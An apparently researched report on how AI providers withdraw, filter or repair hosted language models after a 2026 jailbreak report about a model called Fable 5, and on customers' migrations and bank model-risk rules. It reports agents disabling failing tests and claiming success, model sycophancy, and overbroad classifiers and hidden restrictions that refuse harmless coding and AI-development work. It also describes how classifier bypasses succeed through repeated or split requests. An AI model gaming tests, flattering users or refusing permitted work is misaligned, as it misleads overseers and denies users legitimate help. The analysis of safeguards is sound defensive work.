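Since the episode, Anthropic has promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as those that do devastating damage to power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, which should shorten detection. Neither measure commits Anthropic to withdrawing a model faster or sets a deadline for doing so.

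Fable 5's customers had access for three days and lost it without notice, despite the ordinary promises of 60 days' notice from Anthropic and at least 12 months' availability on Bedrock. Those promises concern retirement and may not have applied, because Anthropic described the action as a suspension and AWS described it as revoking access. Suspension may therefore be a second way to avoid a notice period, alongside the written exceptions, and it stops the flawed behaviour just as effectively while it lasts.

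### Models that customers have used for longer

There is no clear public example of a provider withdrawing a long-pinned commercial model within hours because it was dangerous. The nearest case is OpenAI's shutdown of its Codex models, including `code-davinci-002`, in March 2023. Killed by OpenAI, an anonymous list of the company's discontinued products, says customers got three days' notice for a model more than a year old. The list gives no safety reason, and it names GPT-4o as the recommended replacement, although OpenAI didn't release that model until 2024. The entry is not firm evidence, and even if accurate, it would show only that a provider can drop an established model at short notice.

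A model's age should make little difference to the technical work of withdrawing it. A server can refuse requests for a year-old snapshot as easily as for a new one, and Amazon's quick notice suggests that a cloud company can act the same evening. Age matters more to the decision, because switching a model off breaks more software with every month that customers build on it, and the provider needs stronger evidence before it will accept that damage. A legal order or an attack already under way might lead the provider to decide within an afternoon. With a disputed report like Amazon's about Fable 5, the provider of a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have more reason to keep arguing, or to look for a repair that left the model running.

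## The view that most flaws can be repaired without withdrawal: which fixes reach which copies

People who favour repair argue that a flaw usually affects a small part of what a model does, while withdrawal takes away all of it. If users can get the insurer's model to write attack code, the provider can block those requests and still let the model summarise claims. Providers make this argument most often, and they have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic made the argument in June 2026, when it objected to losing Fable 5 over a narrow bypass.

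A repair outside the weights also shortens the effective rollback time, because customers don't have to migrate or spend months testing a replacement. But a filter on Anthropic's servers doesn't protect a copy on someone else's servers, and some flaws are hard for any filter to recognise.

### Classifiers and their errors

An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the large model writes it. Each scores how likely the text is to fall into a forbidden category, and the serving software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

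A classifier can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one, and lowering its threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model. The margin also limits what some bypasses achieve, because a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier often unlocks only something inside the margin, such as routine security work.

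Adjusting a classifier to catch more harmful requests can also make it block many more harmless ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the provider lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99.5% but wrongly flags 2%, it blocks about 20,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the harmful request could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not be for a filter against bad language.

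AWS warned in its model card for Fable 5 that refusal rates were "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models, and advised developers to plan for refusals as a normal outcome. A blocked request returns a successful response with a field that gives the reason, so software that checks only for error codes will miss the block.

Some filters also work without the user's knowledge. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on certain work to develop advanced language models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. Hidden filters are a particular problem for customers who pin a version, because their tests may show worse answers with no sign of the cause.

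### Fixes other than filters

A provider can change the system prompt only where it writes the prompt. Anthropic writes the system prompt for Fable 5 on claude.ai and in the Claude apps. Customers who build software on the API, Bedrock or Foundry normally supply their own. A change like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 would therefore not reach an insurer that calls the API with its own instructions.

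Another fix is to send flagged requests to a different model. Anthropic's own apps do this by default, showing the user a notice and answering with an Opus model. API customers have to opt in. According to Anthropic, its servers could retry the request automatically on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* directs Foundry customers to build the retry into their own software. Bedrock customers also send the retry themselves, and AWS gives them five minutes to claim a credit towards its cost.

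AWS has described Fable 5's fallback inconsistently. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model "automatically falls back to Opus 4.8" when a request triggers the guardrails. Going by AWS's model card, however, a Bedrock customer who relied on this fallback would get a refusal.

Rerouting protects only against abilities that the second model lacks. In Anthropic's tests of Amazon's report, Opus 4.8 was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5, including on the demonstration exploit. Opus has its own safeguards, but switching to the older model removed little capability for that task.

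Operators can also limit how much a customer uses the model. In June 2026 Microsoft gave pay-as-you-go customers a default quota of zero requests per minute for Fable 5, compared with 40 for Opus 4.8, and let them apply for more. A quota of zero has the same effect as withdrawal for customers who haven't been granted a higher one. It isn't clear whether Microsoft set the quota at launch or because of the suspension. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to the whole service if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer questions about its use.

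Sometimes the operator can switch off one feature. On 30 April 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped accepting requests of more than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while shorter requests worked as before. Anthropic also refuses requests for code execution when a Claude model runs on Microsoft's hardware, and AWS won't run background jobs for customers who choose to have none of their data stored. None of these restrictions was a response to a safety flaw, but each left the rest of the model working. The operator can't switch off tools that the customer runs, so if an agent misuses the insurer's claims database, the insurer has to disconnect the database.

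The remaining fix is to retrain the model and release the new weights under a new name. By late November 2026 Anthropic was selling Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Foundry. It didn't plan to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, so customers could keep using the older weights for months after a corrected version came out.

### Which fixes reach which copies

The table below shows who must act for each fix to reach each copy. "Probably" marks an inference from how the operator runs its ordinary cloud, and "unclear" marks a point that the companies' documentation doesn't settle.

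| Fix | Provider's own API | Provider-operated cloud | Partner-operated cloud (Bedrock) | Hosted fine-tune | Government or isolated cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Provider | Provider | Probably AWS, with the provider's classifier | Possibly the cloud company | Probably the cloud's operator | User |
| System prompt | Customer; provider in its own apps | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | User |
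| Rerouting | Provider, if the customer opts in | Provider on Claude Platform on AWS, if the customer opts in; customer on Foundry | Customer | Unclear | Probably customer | User |
| Rate limit or suspension | Provider | Provider or cloud company | AWS | Cloud company | Probably the cloud company | Nobody |
| Switching off a feature | Provider | Provider | AWS | Unclear | Unclear | User |
| New weights, new name | Customer switches | Customer switches | Customer switches | Customer trains again | Customer switches once the version arrives | User downloads them |

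Anthropic can act alone most often on its own API and on the clouds where it runs the model. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude whether the model runs on Microsoft's hardware or Anthropic's, and Microsoft confirms that Fable 5's input and output classifiers work there. Anthropic also decides who can use Mythos 5 on Microsoft's cloud. AWS (2026) says that model runs without those classifiers.

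Microsoft has its own filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other things. As of December 2025, every customer of its OpenAI models could adjust how severe content had to be before a filter acted. Only "managed customers" could apply for approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, and Microsoft had closed that group to new customers. Customers could turn off some optional checks without approval, including the one for attempts to override the model's instructions. Microsoft says its default filters apply to all models except audio ones, but it sells Claude as a non-Microsoft product, and it's unclear whether the filters cover Claude.

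AWS lists three layers of safeguards on Bedrock, which are the refusals that each developer trains into its model, the developer's usage policy and AWS's own abuse detection. Customers can add another filter, Guardrails, and configure it themselves. Fable 5's blocking classifiers also work on Bedrock, but AWS runs the servers, so Anthropic presumably needs AWS to install each new classifier version. Neither company has made clear which one could turn the classifiers off.

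Protection is less certain for fine-tunes. In April 2026 AWS said that it might run its abuse classifiers on models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock. AWS's later description, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, no longer includes that statement. Even if AWS still runs them, a classifier that reports abuse afterwards may not block it. Fine-tuning can also change which requests the model itself refuses.

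AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 on GovCloud, its separate cloud for US agencies and their contractors. Anthropic's rules on data retention, safety review and access also apply there. Microsoft's government clouds usually offer only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap between the old and new versions. Microsoft doesn't offer every version there, so a corrected version may reach those customers late or never. If it arrives, they have to leave the old one much sooner than customers on the commercial cloud do.

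Nobody can repair a model's weights remotely once a user has downloaded them. OpenAI has released some models, such as gpt-oss-120b, for anyone to download and run. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days, but it doesn't do this for the downloadable ones, even though they run on its own servers. When a user runs one on their own computer, no company sees the requests. The user could add a filter, but someone who wants the flawed behaviour has no reason to.

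### Fixed weights as an obstacle

Pinning rules out the most direct repair, which would be to correct a model's weights and keep its name so that every customer got the correction at the next request. Microsoft does not change a model's weights once the model reaches general availability on Foundry, and it promises that security patches to the surrounding software "don't affect outputs". A correction that stopped a harmful answer would affect outputs, so Microsoft would need to release it as a new version.

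The promise doesn't cover preview models, whose weights Microsoft says might change. In June 2026 Microsoft still labelled Fable 5 and every Opus, Sonnet and Haiku model on Foundry a preview. Its terms would therefore have allowed a silent correction, but Anthropic's promise of fixed weights for each model name would not have.

Filters sit outside the weights, so they can be added to a pinned model without changing its weights, but they make pinning less useful to customers. A programmer who had pinned Fable 5 and returned to it on 1 July found the same model name, with a new classifier that interrupted ordinary debugging more often. Anthropic had kept its promise about the weights, but the programmer could no longer rely on earlier tests to predict what the software would do.

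### The repair of Fable 5

Fable 5's new classifier is the best-documented repair of this kind. Anthropic trained it during the 18 days the model was out of service, and it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The model may still answer in rare cases, but Anthropic says the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company admits that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say by how much.

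According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the order, tested the old and new safeguards and called both extraordinarily strong. Amazon's testers helped improve the safeguards. Amazon's approval carries some weight because it had reported the flaw, although it also sells the model.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do against a new one. It would also offer limited protection against somebody who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

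1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a partial answer may be useless, but the calculation shows why a provider also needs to notice and suspend people who keep trying.

Fable 5 is weaker evidence for repair without withdrawal than it first appears, because Anthropic repaired the model while nobody could use it. If it had stayed in service, the technique would have kept working until the classifier was ready, unless Anthropic had first added a cruder block, such as refusing all security work. It isn't public how much of the 18 days went on training the classifier and how much on talks with the government.

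The new classifier was in place on Bedrock as soon as Fable 5 returned there, though the two companies had more than two weeks to prepare. A later change seems to have reached the cloud platforms more slowly. On 6 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and on its own platform, with Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS "to follow". Ten weeks later, in mid-October, Anthropic still described the clouds that way in an article it had revised since the update. It may have forgotten to change the line. If not, the same model was running with different filters on different platforms, including Foundry, which Anthropic operates itself.

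The August update made the filter less strict, so nobody had a safety reason to hurry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology questions Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity filter with Fable 5.1 in September. It reported 60% fewer false alarms, partly because it now allowed customers to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June was therefore permitted on its successor less than three months later. Either the first repair was too broad or Anthropic had become more confident in its other safeguards.

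### Sharing customers' data to catch misuse

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a customer who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests or repeats a trick until it works. To catch that, someone has to store the traffic and look for patterns across exchanges. If the model runs on a cloud platform, someone also has to decide which company may read customers' prompts.

When Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers had to share data with Anthropic, including their prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review, and AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". In another announcement the same day, AWS advertised Bedrock as keeping customers' data within its own infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

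By the launch of Fable 5.1, AWS required review by Amazon's staff instead of Anthropic's. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock doesn't share customers' content with model developers, and the setting that used to allow sharing no longer does. AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. If a customer's settings forbid storage, Bedrock refuses the request.

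The new arrangement is better for customers' privacy, but flaws may take longer to detect. Anthropic trains the classifiers but no longer sees the Bedrock traffic that could show where they fail, so it depends on AWS to notice a pattern and warn it. On Foundry, Anthropic reviews flagged content itself, so an attack spread across both clouds would leave some of the evidence with AWS and some with Anthropic.

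Until 31 December 2026, some large customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt from data storage when they use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock. If AWS learns of a new bypass, it can't search these customers' earlier traffic for it. The programme is meant to replace the exemption with storage that the customer controls and automated systems can still check.

### Flaws that a filter can't easily recognise

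Filters work best when one exchange contains enough to identify the problem, as a request for help with a weapon usually does. Sycophancy is usually hard to identify from one exchange because a single flattering reply looks much like ordinary encouragement, and the fault lies in how often the model flatters and whom. A classifier strict enough to catch it would also block much deserved praise. This fits OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in April 2025, when the company changed the system prompt but still went back to the old model.

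Subtle errors are even harder to catch. Suppose the insurer's model sometimes leaves an exclusion out of a claims summary. A general classifier would have to read the letter and work out what the summary should have contained, which is most of the original task. The insurer could write a narrower check, such as one that searches each letter for the word "exclusion" and compares it with the summary. That might work well, but it would protect only that insurer, and only after somebody had noticed the error.

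Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, raise a similar difficulty. A programming agent that can't make a test pass may disable the test and report success. A filter can't simply block agents from disabling tests, because that is sometimes the right thing to do. Monitoring a whole session, as OpenAI can with GPT-6 Astra, gives more context. But AWS presented the improvement as a new model, Fable 5.1, which it said was less likely to disable a failing test and would admit when it was stuck. Customers who stayed on Fable 5 didn't get that improvement through a filter.

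Anthropic's plans for handling flaws concentrate on deliberate misuse. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would take into account how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. These measures make sense for deciding how quickly to tighten a classifier, but they would be of little use for ranking a model that flatters its users or leaves exclusions out of claims summaries, since neither flaw needs an attacker.

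Nobody has published a count of model flaws by remedy, so the claim that *most* can be repaired in place is untested. The claim is plausible for bugs in the serving software, such as Claude's three bugs of 2025, and for misuse that a classifier can recognise. For sycophancy, subtle errors and bad habits in agents, switching to different weights is usually the more reliable repair, and a customer who has pinned the old weights gets that repair only by changing models.

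## The view that sudden replacement is itself a risk: what changes when a model is swapped

A customer who changes models to escape one flaw may pick up others. Engineers have often spent months learning their current model's flaws and building around them. If the insurer knows its model sometimes leaves exclusions out of claims summaries, staff can check for them, but it has no such checks for the mistakes of a model it has just started using. On this view, stable versions protect the people who depend on the software, and an abrupt withdrawal can do more harm than the flaw.

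The strength of this argument depends on whom the flaw hurts. The insurer can weigh faulty summaries against a broken claims system because it suffers much of the harm from both. If strangers are using the same model to break into hospital computers, the insurer's need for stability is a poor guide to what the provider should do.

### Why a better model can break an application

Developers usually write a prompt, the instructions sent with each request, by trial and error against one model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the software company Tursio moved its search product, which turns plain-English questions into database queries, off GPT-4-32k, an early OpenAI model. All the product's tests passed on the old model, but with the same prompts only 98% passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally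 and did not fill in what the prompts left out, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". A single search made 33 model calls on average, so even a rare mistake could spoil the result.

Format matters because other software has to read the answer. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's program couldn't interpret. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. While replacing Claude 3 Haiku, the team rejected two OpenAI models that couldn't reliably produce XML, the labelled format the service requires.

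A new model may also decline to answer at a different rate. Verint's service lets the model reply that it doesn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that reply less often than the old model on the company's own test questions (4.3% against 11.7%), but more often on a public test set (8.0% against 5.5%).

A request that worked with the old model may fail with the new one. Anthropic removed three settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Requests that include them now return an error. A developer who had lowered the temperature to get more consistent answers has to remove that setting as well as change the model's name. A replacement can also be too slow. Verint dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its median response time on the public questions was 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.19 for the old model.

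### Measured changes between versions

In 2023 the main worry was that providers changed models without telling customers. Ma, Yang and Kästner (*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, 2023) showed in a case study of toxic-comment detection software that such updates could reduce performance. They argued that regression testing, which reruns old tests after a change, needed rethinking for language models because the same request can produce different answers and it is often unclear what counts as correct. Pinning has since removed much of the surprise, but customers still face the change when they switch versions.

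Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what changes when one model replaces another, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 public test questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name between runs. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation.

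From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on the instruction-following questions rose by 1.9 points, but results got reliably worse on 8.3% of those questions and better on 11.3%. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 when the scoring ignored surface formatting. A reader might hardly notice that loss, but it would affect a program that expects an exact format. GPT-5.6 Sol also used 36% more tokens per request on these questions, which adds to the cost.

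Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across all their comparisons, none of which they could have established by running each question only once. They chose test sets on which the models could improve or get worse, so the shares would probably be smaller for easy, routine work.

Agents have more ways to go wrong because they act through tool calls, which look up or change records. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6 on 711 business tasks, each run five times. An attempt passed only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state. GPT-5.6 scored between 3.7 and 8.7 points lower, although its Sol version had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent evaluations. In about two-thirds of the marked regressions, the agent had written a wrong value or done something extra, such as opening a duplicate support ticket.

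Toloka, which sells evaluation services, tested the two generations months apart, so hidden changes in OpenAI's serving software may explain part of the gap. The other 11 upgrades it measured within a model family all raised the score, so a fall in the average looks unusual. An upgrade that raises the average can still break particular tasks.

OpenAI told developers that GPT-5.6 needed "minimal changes to the underlying harness", meaning the software around the model, and quoted a customer who got its best results by swapping in the model without changing anything else. This is compatible with Toloka's result, since customers' tasks differ. Verint's old prompt also worked well on its new models, and none of three methods of rewriting it brought a clear improvement. A customer can't tell beforehand whether its own swap will go as well.

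### From inventory to full switch

A careful migration starts with an inventory. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, recommends recording each application's model version, region, owner and retirement stage. Finding every use of a model can take some searching. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied about 3,900 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move software off retired models. In 94% of them, developers had to edit source code rather than just a settings file, and in 26%, the model's name appeared in three or more files.

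The customer then needs a test set of realistic requests and a way to judge the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set that includes past failures and rerunning it whenever the model version changes. The tests check for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, so the answers need not match the old ones word for word. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from hundreds of customers' workloads, and people still had to inspect them. Testing tools can also be withdrawn. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown.

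Verint then compared 11 candidates that had already passed its checks on privacy, bias and licensing. It eliminated two for format errors, three because it couldn't show that they were more accurate than the old model, and one for slowness. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommended as the replacement, was the most accurate, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region Verint needed. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights, and used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers needed to process files.

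Before switching fully, the customer can send a small share of real traffic to the new model, a method called a canary release. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's guide, describes a fictional retailer whose canary release revealed delays that earlier tests had missed. The retailer returned its live product pages to the old model and kept the new one for text it could prepare in advance. After an emergency withdrawal, a customer can't return to the old model in this way.

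Switching traffic to the new model takes minutes, but preparing for the switch takes longer. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and its new test procedure cut later ones to a couple of weeks. AWS estimates two days to two weeks for customers who use its migration framework, though it has an interest in making a move to Bedrock look easy.

Many developers don't start migrating in time. Kim estimates that they made 82% of the changes after the model's shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days late. The median change touched only two files, so developers probably spent most of the delay waiting rather than working. The 82% figure overstates how many applications broke, because reviewers classed only 40% of the late migrations in a sample as repairs to production software. Most of the others looked like planned changes or tidying up.

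Longer notice seems to help, though not consistently. Developers leaving Anthropic models retired on 60 to 114 days' notice made 89% of the changes late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, only 13% were late, but for an OpenAI vision model with six months' notice, 97% were.

Some applications failed without anyone noticing. Their code caught the error from the retired model and substituted a default answer, so one breed-identification feature always returned "Golden Retriever". An insurer whose software handled errors this way could keep issuing blank or wrong summaries after the provider switched off the flawed model.

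### How many test cases a comparison needs

Small differences in error rate take a surprising amount of testing to detect. Suppose the insurer's current model makes a serious error in 2% of summaries, and the insurer wants to know whether a replacement would raise that to 3%. It gives each model a separate random sample of *n* letters. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good (95% confidence), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The usual approximation is

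n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen confidence and power, and the middle term reflects how much the error counts vary by chance. The formula gives about 3,800 letters for each model. At three minutes per summary, checking all 7,600 takes 380 hours, or about two weeks for five people. With only 200 letters per model, the insurer would expect four errors from one model and six from the other, a difference that often occurs by chance.

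Giving both models the same letters can reduce the number needed. If the new model repeated all the old one's errors and added some of its own, about 800 letters would be enough. But Xu and Wu found that successive versions improve on some questions and get worse on others. If the two models' errors are unrelated, using the same letters barely reduces the number.

Automatic grading saves staff time but introduces its own errors. Verint's best grader accepted about 90% of correct answers to the company's own questions and roughly 38% of wrong ones. A grader like that would show a one-point rise in the summary error rate as a rise of about half a point, and would also wrongly mark many good summaries as bad. The insurer would need more than 50,000 letters per model to detect the rise.

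Large failures are much easier to find. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 135 letters per model, which two people could check in a day. In an emergency, the insurer could therefore quickly rule out a large drop in quality and switch while still unsure about smaller differences.

### Keeping a second model ready

Customers can do most of this work before they need it. If the insurer keeps a tested second model available, it may only have to change a setting to switch in an emergency. Nagvekar advises that every production application should have a tested fallback, and that requests should go through a configurable name so that engineers can redirect them without releasing new code. A customer with these preparations has much less reason to ask a provider to keep a dangerous model running.

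Few of the projects Kim studied were prepared to switch models. Only 3% of the migrations involved software that already sent requests through a layer that makes switching models easier, and another 4% added one during the move. Migrations with the layer were about as likely to come after shutdown (70%) as those without it (72%). Of the migrations that named a destination, 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test, so developers may never have properly compared many of the new models with the old ones.

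Kim's data come from public code, and large companies may do better. But popular projects were as likely to be late as obscure ones, so having many users evidently doesn't guarantee preparation.

A fallback also has to stay available when the main model is removed. Mythos 5 couldn't have replaced Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, because both became unavailable at the same time. A model from another provider offers more protection, but the customer may need to write and test separate prompts for it. Availability can also be a problem because Microsoft doesn't always offer the old and new versions of a model in the same region.

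The fallback model will also reach retirement. Verint already has to replace models about once a year across more than a dozen products, and keeping a second model for each would add to that work. AWS (2026) offers an automated migration service that avoids recommending any model within 90 days of its end of life. Regulated firms may need more than testing before they can use a fallback. According to The AI Wire's summary, their migrations can stall at validation, where people have to complete mandatory reviews.

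## Why banks and medical-device makers pin versions: model risk rules

Those mandatory reviews are part of model risk management, the rules and practices that banks and other regulated firms follow to validate, monitor and control the models they use. Banks developed them for statistical models, such as formulas that estimate a borrower's chance of default. People often blame these rules for pinning, arguing that a bank pins a version because it has validated it, and then can't leave a flawed model until it has validated another.

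Validation gives banks and medical-device makers a good reason to pin model versions, and it can take longer than a 60-day notice period. But the rules mainly control when a firm may start using a new model, and firms remain free to stop using an old one. In the United States, the main model risk guidance for banks has excluded generative AI since April 2026.

### The 2011 guidance for US banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. US banks worked from this guidance, usually known as SR 11-7, for 15 years. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with some distance from a model's developers should criticise the model and have enough influence to get it changed. The regulators also wanted someone at the bank to have the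 authority to restrict a model's use.

Several provisions favoured pinning. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and list separately any variation that needed its own validation. Only approved people could alter a model's code, and the bank had to log every change. These rules are hard to follow with an alias, because nobody at the bank approves its changes. A snapshot gives the bank's validators a fixed version to test.

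The guidance also covered models bought from vendors, even if the vendor kept their workings secret. Banks were to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. A bank that had followed this advice for a language model would have been better prepared than most customers for the sudden loss of Fable 5.

It was debatable whether a language model counted as a model, because the regulators' definition required quantitative output, and text such as a summary of a letter isn't quantitative. But the regulators also said that banks should put more qualitative methods through a rigorous control process, so a cautious bank had reason to apply similar checks either way.

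SR 11-7 was guidance, not regulation, but later assurances from the OCC suggest that some banks or examiners treated it as a set of fixed requirements. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require annual validation, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Reduces Regulatory Burden on Community Banks Ahead of Broader Industry Reforms*. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

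### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, but the regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

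A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for them through their ordinary risk management. The new text also covers vendors in less detail. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the expectations for validating vendor models as "streamlined", and the text no longer includes advice to plan for the loss of a vendor's model.

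Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to manage the risks of generative AI, even without specific guidance. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for public information on AI models, including generative ones.

The OCC published a framework for its examiners on 4 November, after state bank supervisors published one for theirs in September. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", a term from an executive order, and tells examiners to consider what could happen if a system fails, however sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve closer attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new duties, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

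The OCC's framework doesn't require banks to pin model versions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation when they rely on models that a third party updates continuously. But Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's warning that a single validation may not be enough if model updates or a vendor's modifications change how the system behaves. A bank can respond by pinning the version, monitoring the model more closely, or both. Even a pinned version needs some monitoring, because the filters around it can change.

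Separate guidance from 2023 covers banks' dealings with outside suppliers, and US regulators proposed a looser replacement on 11 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the draft omits the earlier lists of points to consider when a bank negotiates a contract or monitors a supplier. Banks would remain responsible for regulated work that suppliers do for them. The regulators later extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

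If the draft takes effect, a bank will depend more on its own contracts to learn about model changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that a vendor may change the underlying model without changing the contract, and recommends terms that cover such changes. If a bank bought a chatbot from a software company that calls OpenAI or Anthropic, it may not even know which model the chatbot uses.

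### Canada, Britain, Singapore and the European Union

Canada's guidance, by contrast, explicitly includes AI. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models, including those from vendors. Firms must identify their models, rate the risk of each and have someone independent of the developers review them. When commenters asked for a narrower definition of a model, OSFI replied that it had left the definition broad on purpose. If the insurer that summarises claims letters were federally regulated in Canada, its summariser would probably be covered, though the checks could be light if the risk was low.

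Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a language model fits it more easily than it fits the definition in SR 11-7. The authority expects banks to consider restricting a model when validation or monitoring reveals a serious problem.

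In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for financial institutions on managing the risks of AI, including generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, judge how much each one matters, and test, monitor and control changes accordingly.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology services in general, which probably include access to a hosted language model. Firms must record, test and approve changes to their technology systems. For services that support critical or important functions, they must also identify alternatives and have tested exit plans, so that they can leave a supplier without disrupting their business.

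| Rules | Status | Language models covered? | Provisions that bear on stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, 2011 | Replaced in April 2026 | Debatable | Limits on use; contingency plans for vendor models |
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Not enforceable | No | Limits on use; closer monitoring |
| OCC framework, 2026 | For examiners; no new duties | Yes | Tested suspension and fallback for riskier uses |
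| Canada's E-23 | Regulator's expectations from May 2027 | Yes | Limits on use; contingency planning; decommissioning |
| Britain's SS1/23 | Regulator's expectations since May 2024 | Probably | Restrictions on failing models |
| Singapore's guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Monitoring and control of changes |
| EU's DORA | Binding since January 2025 | Probably, as a technology service | Tested exit plans for important functions |

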